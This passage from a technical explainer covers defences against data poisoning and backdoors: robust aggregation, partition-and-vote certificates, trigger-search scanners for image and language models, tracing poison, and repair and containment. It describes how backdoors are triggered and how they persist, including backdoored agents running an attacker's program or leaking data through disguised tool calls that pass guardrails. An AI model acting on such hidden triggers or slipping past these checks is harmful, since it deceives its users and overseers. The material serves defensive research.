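For 10,000 weights and 1% poison, that error is one standard deviation. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that most natural ways of extending the median to many dimensions have the same problem. The Tukey median is an exception, but it takes far too long to compute. The first efficient methods whose error does not grow with d appeared in 2016.

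These methods use the spread of the data to find poisoned points. Suppose clean gradients have a variance of 1 in each of 10,000 dimensions. A typical one then lies √10,000 = 100 from the mean, so an attacker can place every poisoned gradient 100 away in the same direction without any of them being unusually far from the mean. At a poison rate of 1%, this shifts the mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1, but it also raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 100. Like the spectral signature filter, the algorithm removes the points farthest along the direction of greatest variance, but it repeats this until no direction has too much variance.

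This stopping rule limits the damage. Poison at a distance D from the clean mean moves the mean by about εD and adds about εD² to the variance. If the algorithm continues until the added variance is at most σ², then εD² ≤ σ², which gives

shift = εD ≤ σ√ε

The best achievable error depends on what the developer can assume about the clean data. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Assumption about the clean data | Best achievable error | At 1% poison |
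|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped, with variance 1 in every direction | ε | 0.01 |
| Variance 1, with tails no heavier than a bell curve's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.1 |
| None | No limit | – |

Without any assumption, no method can give a guarantee, because the most extreme points might be genuine.

The guarantees also require a lot of data. According to *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025), they usually assume on the order of d ÷ ε² examples, where d is the number of weights and ε is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. For 10,000 weights and 1% poison, that is about 100 million examples. With fewer, even the average of the clean points is off by more than ε.

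Sever applies the idea to a whole training run. The developer trains a model as usual, computes every example's gradient at the finished weights, removes the examples farthest along the direction of greatest variance, and trains again. To keep a model at bad weights, poisoned examples need large gradients that consistently oppose those of the clean data, which makes them stand out. If the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and there are enough clean examples, then with a probability of at least 90%, the clean gradient at the final weights is at most on the order of σ√ε.

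For a linear classifier, this means that the clean loss is close to its minimum, but for a neural network it means only that the clean loss is nearly flat at the final weights. A backdoored network can meet that condition because the clean data do not contain the trigger.

On the Enron spam data with 1% poison, the worst attack raised Sever's error from 3% on clean data to 7.3%. The alternatives had worst-case errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. At 3% poison, 6 of 48 attacks got past two rounds of removal, with errors as high as 13.5%. The model already fitted some of the poisoned emails, so their gradients were zero until the first rounds had removed other poison. A third round brought the error down to at most 7.4%. Diakonikolas and colleagues generated these attacks with Koh and colleagues' method, which predates Sever, so an attack designed against Sever might be more effective.

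### Splitting the data and taking a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a defence that needs no assumptions about the clean data. The developer splits the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and uses the answer that gets the most votes. A hash of each example determines which part it goes into, so adding or removing one example never moves the others. Training must also be repeatable, so the developer fixes the random seed and the order of the examples.

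Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 380 for answer A over answer B. An example that the attacker adds or removes changes only one part, and therefore at most one model and one vote. At worst, that model switches from A to B, which reduces A's lead of 240 by two. After 120 changes, the vote is tied at 500 each. In general, the number of changes needed to reach a tie is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2

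Ties go to whichever answer comes first in a fixed list. The prediction is certified against 120 changes if A comes first, and against 119 if B does. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old version may be in one part and the new version in another. About 60 replacements could therefore produce a tie.

The certificate holds whatever the added examples contain and however much the attacker knows. It also applies to data that are already poisoned, so if an attacker has added up to 119 examples, removing them all would not change the answer. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that this kind of defence also covers backdoors. For backdoors, the vote on the input with the trigger must have a large enough lead. The developer still has to estimate how much poison there is, because the votes do not measure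 it.

### What the vote costs

The certificate can be at most half the number of models, so stronger protection requires more parts with less data in each. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results, and its last column shows how many additions or removals at least half of the test pictures can withstand and still be labeled correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
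|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to learn from 20 examples per part, but on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, splitting the data into more parts reduced both accuracy and protection. Nine changes is also far fewer than the 500 pictures that the gradient-matching attack altered on CIFAR-10.

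The loss of accuracy was worse on a harder task, for which Wang and Feizi used 1.28 million small photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.5% for a single model to 35.9% with the data split into 3 parts and 18.3% with 16, and a prediction from 16 models can be certified against at most eight changes to the data. The computing time was more manageable. Because each model had less to learn, they made the networks narrower, which cut the total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9, but classifying the test pictures took six to eight times as long.

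Wang and colleagues show that if their lethal dose conjecture is true, no defence can beat partition-and-vote by more than a constant factor, as long as partition-and-vote trains its models with the most data-efficient learner.

Voting can help even when there is too much poison for the certificate. When Wang and Feizi planted a large square trigger in 32 pictures, it worked 70.3% of the time on a single model and 22.5% on the 16-part vote. With 1,281 poisoned pictures, it worked about 99% of the time on both. A one-pixel trigger in the same number of pictures worked 67.4% of the time on a single model but only 0.4% on the vote. Splitting the data leaves each part with about the same poison rate but only about a sixteenth of the poisoned pictures, and many backdoors need a minimum number to work.

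### Tighter certificates

The simple vote ignores how models that voted for other answers would choose between the top two. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round that uses this information. Suppose 450 models vote for "dog", 350 for "cat", and the other 200 spread their votes over many animals. The lead of 100 certifies the answer against 50 changes. All 1,000 models then choose between dog and cat. If 150 of the 200 choose dog, the result is 600 to 400, and the certificate doubles to 100 changes. The attacker could also try to change which answers reach the second round, but in this example that would take more changes.

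On CIFAR-10, with the training data split into 50 parts, the best version certified correct answers for 61.5% of test images against ten changes to the training data, compared with 50.3% for an earlier method with overlapping parts. Both methods required training 1,600 models.

Certificates can be much larger if the attacker can change labels but not pictures, because every model can then safely learn visual features from the whole unlabelled dataset. With the training data split into 1,000 parts, this version of Levine and Feizi's method had 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for at least half of the test pictures were certified to withstand 392 changed labels.

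In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels it takes to switch each model's vote, rather than assuming that one is enough. If ten models vote 8 to 2 and each needs at least 40 changed labels to switch, a tie takes at least 120 changes instead of 3. On CIFAR-10, their method with the training data split into ten parts certified up to 26.5% more label changes at the median than the standard method with 1,000 parts. Their main results apply to infinitely wide neural networks, an idealisation that makes the exact calculation possible. For real networks, they had to use a looser method, which can become useless after a few training steps.

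### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to protect the people whose data a model learns from. It adds randomness to training so that no single example has much effect on the result. If two datasets differ in one example, any outcome of training, such as a model that misclassifies a certain picture, is at most exp(epsilon) times as likely with one dataset as with the other. Epsilon here is a privacy setting, unrelated to the poison rate ε.

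An attacker who alters m examples can be treated as altering them one at a time. Each step multiplies the probability by at most exp(epsilon), so

P(outcome after poisoning) ≤ exp(m × epsilon) × P(outcome on clean data)

With epsilon at 0.1 and ten altered examples, the factor is exp(1), or about 2.7, so an outcome with a 1% chance on clean data can have at most a 2.7% chance after poisoning. With 250 altered examples, the factor is exp(25), or about 72 billion. Even for a one-in-a-million outcome, the limit is then far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. For such an outcome, the limit reaches 100% at about 138 altered examples.

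To get a factor of 2.7 for 250 examples, the developer would have to reduce epsilon to 0.004. In the simplest methods, that means adding 25 times as much noise, which makes the model less accurate.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) designed attacks on two simple types of private learner in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. These worked once the attacker could alter enough examples, but they did less damage than the theory allows. The privacy methods commonly used for neural networks give a weaker guarantee, which adds a small allowance, delta, to the probability. Ma and colleagues showed that this weaker guarantee no longer rules out complete success for an attacker who can alter enough examples.

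### Methods without a guarantee

Data augmentation randomly flips, crops or blends the training pictures, which disrupts poison that depends on exact pixel values. It takes little extra compute, and many developers already use it to improve accuracy. But attackers can design poison to withstand it, and Geiping and colleagues' attack regained most of its success this way. Rezaei and colleagues describe defences of this kind as part of a "cat and mouse" game, in which stronger attacks soon break each new defence.

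Anti-backdoor learning, introduced in 2021, relies on a network learning a trigger faster than it learns ordinary pictures. It isolates the examples whose loss falls unusually quickly at the start of training, then trains the network to unlearn them. Trimmed training relies on the opposite pattern and discards the examples with the highest loss. Either pattern could hold, depending on the attack, because a network trains on a trigger far more often when it appears in thousands of pictures than when it appears in 250. The attacker chooses the number of poisoned examples and how obvious the trigger is, so relying on either pattern is risky.

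### Certificates for language models

Voting is harder when the answer is text, because changing one token affects all the tokens after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token and continue from the winner. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it. Ghitu and Wicker certify both "stability", meaning that no token changes, and "validity", meaning that the models do not produce a particular harmful text.

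One test split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight model on each. For at least half of the test requests, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the models' vote produce a different valid tool call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, the time per answer rose from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds, although running the models in parallel would avoid most of the delay.

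The guarantees were much weaker for preference training with DPO, in experiments with 20 parts and models of 1 to 4 billion weights. With the simple vote, Ghitu and Wicker could certify an average of only about the first six tokens against one change to the data, and less than one token against nine. They could rule out a specific harmful text more easily, certifying about 8 to 9 tokens against nine changes. In a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, voting cut the highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

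Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem. Poison in the pretraining data could also affect every vote at once, because all the models in a vote are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

To close that gap, the developer would have to pretrain a separate model on each part of the data. Certifying even a unanimous answer against 250 added documents takes at least 500 models. If the developer has 10 trillion tokens, each of the 500 models gets 20 billion, which at 20 tokens per weight is enough for 1 billion weights. A single model trained on the whole dataset could have 500 billion weights. Training the 500 small models would take only about 1/500 as much computation as training the large one, and running all of them would take about as much as running the large one. However, a vote among small models is unlikely to match one large model on difficult tasks.

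Sever has a different problem at this scale. With 100 million documents and a billion weights, its table of gradients would have 10¹⁷ entries, and the developer would have to pretrain the model several times.

In post-training, developers can get more protection from each vote by putting all of a supplier's examples in the same part of the data, instead of assigning examples individually. In the earlier example of 20 annotators judging 50,000 pairs of responses, the developer could train one model on each annotator's judgements. A dishonest annotator would then control one vote in 20, however many judgements they falsified, and it would take five dishonest annotators to turn a 15 to 5 vote into a tie. Developers could do the same with websites in pretraining, but an attacker who left comments on thousands of sites would still reach every part.

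## Finding and repairing a poisoned model

Filters and robust training can both fail, so a developer may have to check a finished model for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Before changing anything, the developer should save the model, its training data and any logs, because a failed repair could destroy evidence. If the model has already produced a known bad output, the developer can also repeat the request with web search and other outside text switched off. If the bad output then disappears, it probably came from that outside text rather than from training.

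### Rebuilding a classifier's trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) showed how to find a backdoor in an image classifier using only the model and some correctly labelled pictures. Making a clean network label every picture as a 4 would require changing much of each picture, but a small patch is enough if an attacker has trained the network to respond to one with that label.

The method searches for that patch. It blends a pattern Δ into each picture x through a mask m:

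x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

Where the mask is 0 the picture stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a given label t, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(f(x′), t) + λ × (sum of the mask)

over the clean pictures. The left-hand term is small when the network gives the altered pictures the label t, and the right-hand term keeps the patch small. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the pictures.

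It repeats the search for every label and checks whether any patch is unusually small, using

anomaly index = (median size − patch size) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the patch sizes from their median, and the constant, 1.4826, makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. If the median patch covers 100 pixels and the MAD is 12, a patch of 16 pixels has an index of (100 − 16) ÷ (1.4826 × 12), or about 4.7. The method flags any index above 2.

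All six backdoored networks in the tests had an index above 3, and the clean counterparts were all below 2. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, the method also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. If patch sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 of the 1,283 labels would fall past the cut-off by chance, so a developer with many labels should examine the most extreme ones first.

The full search of that network took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Dropping unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours, but a full search of the most complex networks could take 17 days.

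The method has trouble with large triggers, because their patches are no longer unusually small. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, it failed once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14. It also failed when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoor, since small patches were then common. If a trigger affects only one kind of picture, the program has to search every pair of labels. *DISTIL* (2025) adds that such searches can cause false alarms by finding patterns that fool a network for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

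### Why language models are harder to search

A digit classifier has ten possible outputs, so ten trigger searches cover them all. A language model can write almost anything, so it has too many possible outputs to search this way. Each search is also harder, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases, and a program cannot adjust a word gradually as it can a pixel's value.

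*ToxScreen* tested the search on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three gradient-guided search methods never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that get a model to misbehave whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

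A simpler method did better. It added each of about 24,000 tokens separately to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the trigger was a single token that the researchers had put on the list. The method also requires about 3.6 million responses per model, and trying every pair of tokens would require 24,000 times as many.

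In one model, the trigger ranked first, but this was meaningless because 97% of random tokens also produced the wrong label. The researchers removed most such false alarms by measuring how strongly each candidate suppressed the link between the model's weights and its normal behaviour. The planted triggers suppressed this link more than the jailbreaks did.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoided guessing by getting the model to reveal its own poison. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

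1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and generates text with 510 different settings.
2. It finds pieces of text that recur in the output.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A trigger tends to draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable, and change what the model would otherwise have written.
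4. It tests the ten best candidates on new prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produced one fixed sentence.

| Model | Weights | Models tested | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
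| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88%. It also found a working trigger in five of six more models whose backdoor inserted security flaws into code. Two rival scanners did worse. On the Llama 3.1 models, for example, BAIT found 77% of the backdoors and ICLScan found 42%, even though ICLScan had to be given the target behaviour in advance.

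The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would do the same about one time in 18. Someone scanning thousands of models in a public repository would need a test on many more clean models.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the backdoor always gives the same output, and is only one layer of defence. The researchers also planted their own backdoors by fine-tuning, whereas a backdoor from a few hundred documents among billions in pretraining may leave much less memorised text to find.

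### Looking at internal activity

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) separated poisoned training examples from clean ones by grouping them according to the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. This method, like the similar spectral signature filter, requires the training data, which someone who downloads a model rarely has.

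Newer methods work on the model alone but often give only a hint of the trigger. On a public model with 7 billion weights, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases close in meaning to the trigger highest, though none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator could start a narrower search from these phrases.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes recognised when test models were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Some of these probes worked even though their training examples did not contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the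 backdoor, which a defender won't have. Both points can be right, because a developer may be able to build the probe without the trigger, but the probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for clearing one before release.

Finding where a model recognises a trigger does not necessarily show how to stop the behaviour it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the output language. Switching off certain other features suppressed the behaviour.

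### Auditing without a trigger

A behavioural audit uses the matched prompts and clean comparison model described earlier. It also requires some idea of what the attacker wanted, as *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues. Models contain countless harmless conditional rules, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with a request for Spanish, and a search for any conditional behaviour would mostly find those.

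The Microsoft scanner works without knowledge of the attacker's target, but its last step still requires a definition of a suspicious change. The researchers used one score to detect backdoors that produce fixed sentences and another for those that produce insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that subtly favoured one company would require a third. An investigator doesn't need to know the attacker's exact goal but probably needs a list of harms to test for.

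Ordinary benchmarks occasionally help reveal poisoning. In *ToxScreen*, poisoning hardly changed average scores on four general benchmarks, but it shifted the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 10 points. Backdoors that disabled refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, while those that made answers negative raised it. A developer can see such a shift only by comparing the model with a matched clean one.

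### Tracing a bad output to its source

Once a developer has a reproducible bad output and the training data, the next step is to find the examples responsible. Influence functions, an obvious choice for this, performed badly in *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022). They traced a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network with precision and recall both below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

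One reason is that a single poisoned example often does very little by itself. Shan and colleagues therefore tested groups. Their method computes how each training example affects the weights in the network's last layer, then uses this to divide the examples into two clusters. It fine-tunes the network to forget one cluster while keeping its performance on everything else, and repeats the input that caused the trouble. The cluster is innocent if

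loss after forgetting ≤ loss before

where the loss is for the bad input with the attacker's label. If the loss rises, the network has become less inclined to give the attacker's answer, so the cluster was helping the attack. The method discards the innocent cluster, divides the remaining examples again, and continues until it cannot remove any more. For the backdoors with false labels, this took at most four rounds.

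| Attack and data | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 minutes |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 2.4 hours |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 minutes |
| Gradient matching, ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Malware backdoor | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 minutes |

With about 5,000 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, a detection method with 98.9% recall and 99.5% precision misses about 55 of them and wrongly flags about 25 clean ones. The missed examples may matter little. In a test on photographs of faces, removing the poisoned photographs the method had missed lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned photographs chosen at random. A developer still has to retrain without the flagged examples and test again, because a few remaining poisoned examples can sometimes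 sustain a backdoor. Because some flagged examples are clean, there is reason to look for a common supplier or upload date before blaming anyone.

In federated learning, the developer never sees the participants' data, so *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing a misclassified input to the participants responsible.

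Shan and colleagues tested their procedure on classifiers, and repeating it on a language model's entire pretraining set would take far more computation. If a scanner has recovered part of the trigger, the developer can start by searching the training data for that text, which takes less computation. For a false claim with no trigger, the developer can search for the names involved and check which sources repeat the claim, though a search for exact words will miss paraphrases. The developer can then use provenance records to find what else came from those sources.

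### Retraining, pruning and unlearning

The most dependable repair is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the poison entered, remove the bad data and train again. If the poison was in a fine-tuning set, this may take only hours. If it entered 60% of the way through pretraining, the developer has to repeat the last 40% of pretraining and all of post-training. Without a record of the order in which the model was trained on the data, the developer may be unable to tell which saved copies are clean.

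Pruning removes the parts of a network that the backdoor uses. Fine-pruning, an early version, removes neurons that contribute little to normal classification and then fine-tunes the network to recover lost accuracy. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that it quickly damaged their traffic-sign network. They had more success pruning neurons that responded to the rebuilt trigger. Removing 30% of the neurons in one layer nearly eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 5 points. Pruning an earlier layer worked better, reducing attack success below 1% in four networks while lowering accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

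Results on language models are less encouraging. *ToxScreen* removed half the attention heads, the components that relate words to each other, from its backdoored models. The success rate of backdoors that disabled refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. When it removed 90% of the heads, backdoors that made answers negative became more active, and scores on the general knowledge test fell to the level of guessing.

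A third repair, which Wang, Yao and colleagues called unlearning, trains the network to give correct answers when the trigger is present. They took a tenth of the original training pictures for most networks, added the rebuilt trigger to a fifth of these and kept the correct labels. The table shows how often the attacker's original trigger still worked after one pass through this data, and after the same amount of training on clean pictures.

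| Network | Before | Clean pictures only | With the rebuilt trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% |
| YouTube faces | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% |
| Public figures' faces | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Trojan Square | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training on clean data hardly helped the first four networks, which had learned their backdoors from poisoned data. It worked on the last two, where the attacker had retuned particular neurons after the network was trained. Knowing roughly how a backdoor got in can therefore help a developer choose a repair.

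"Unlearning" more often means trying to remove the effect of particular training examples, such as poison identified by tracing, without retraining. Pawelczyk and colleagues reported in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) that several practical methods failed to remove the effects of poisoning from image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large computing budget. This does not conflict with the success of "Poison Forensics", which uses unlearning only to see whether one output becomes less likely, a much easier task than producing a model that behaves as if the poison had never been there.

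Some repairs need neither the trigger nor the poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training in the models tested. This method disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to behave well anyway, but it provides no general guarantee that a backdoor is gone.

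### Checking a repair when the trigger is uncertain

Testing a repaired model with only the rebuilt trigger can miss a backdoor that still works. In the Trojan Square network, pruning reduced the rebuilt trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. The rebuilt trigger was less than a tenth of the original's size and in a different place, so it activated partly different neurons.

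*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off backdoors in language models, so testers should try many variants. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor tied to Joe Biden also responded to the names of other US presidents, up to 97% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that one token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time in their smallest model, but that Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

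The developer should keep some of the variants out of the repair and use them only for testing. If the repair works on the variants used in the repair but not on the others, the model has probably learned to ignore a few phrases and kept the backdoor. This is a concern because adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect in Hubinger and colleagues' earlier work on sleeper agents.

The developer should then repeat the whole search. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine triggers for one label, and one round of detection and repair dealt with only one of them. After three rounds, each worked less than 5% of the time. Even then, a clean result gives no evidence about a trigger that none of the test prompts resemble.

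When nobody has found the trigger, developers can test a repair method on the harmless backdoors that Zhang and colleagues suggested planting to measure post-training. If the method leaves the planted backdoor in place, there is little reason to expect that it removed the unknown one.

### Limiting what a surviving backdoor can do

Since no test can rule out every backdoor, the system around the model should limit the damage. One way is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. An agent that summarises documents does not need to send email or read passwords. The agents that Hu and colleagues backdoored ran a command that downloaded and executed an attacker's program. That command would fail on a machine that could connect only to approved addresses.

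Actions with serious consequences, such as payments, deletions and changes to production code, should also need approval from something other than the model. A person can approve rare actions, and fixed rules can handle common ones. A second language model is a weaker check if it was built from the same base model, because it may have the same backdoor.

The check has to examine the agent's actions. In the attack that Pallakonda and colleagues studied, users got the same reply whether or not the agent had made a hidden tool call, so reading the replies would not reveal the theft. Cleaning the input would not help either, because the trigger was an ordinary part of the agent's context. They also cite an earlier attack in which two off-the-shelf guardrail programs failed to stop agents from leaking users' information through calls disguised as searches. A useful rule would therefore cover which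 tool the agent calls, what data the call contains, and where that data is going.

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests a day, ten of them contain the trigger, and the backdoor works half the time. The agent then takes five harmful actions a day. A check that stops 95% of them leaves one every four days, which may be tolerable for a misfiled document but not for a stolen password. Access limits are better for preventing password theft because they can make it impossible.

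Containment helps less when the text itself is harmful, as with bad medical advice. In that case, the remaining options are to check the answers against a trusted source or to stop using the model for that subject.

### Choosing what to do

If nobody knows when the poison entered, the developer should test the saved copy from each training stage, though a base model may not be able to show the behaviour yet. The table assumes the developer has already restricted the suspect model's access.

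| Suspected stage | Access to the data | Cost of retraining | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or preference training | Full | Low | Trace the bad examples, remove their source and retrain from the copy saved before that stage |
| Fine-tuning or preference training | None, or the records are unreliable | Low | Return to the earlier copy and use data from another supplier |
| Pretraining | Full | Affordable | Remove the source and resume from the last copy saved before it entered |
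| Pretraining | Full | Too high | Train against the suspected triggers, test on variants kept out of the repair, keep access limited and exclude the source from the next model |
| Pretraining | None, or the records are unreliable | Affordable | Train again from the start on data with known provenance |
| Someone else's model | None | Low, because a replacement is available | Switch to a model from a different base and repeat any fine-tuning with checked data |
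| Someone else's model | None | High, because there is no replacement | Scan it, attempt a repair, and use it only where a surviving backdoor could do little harm |
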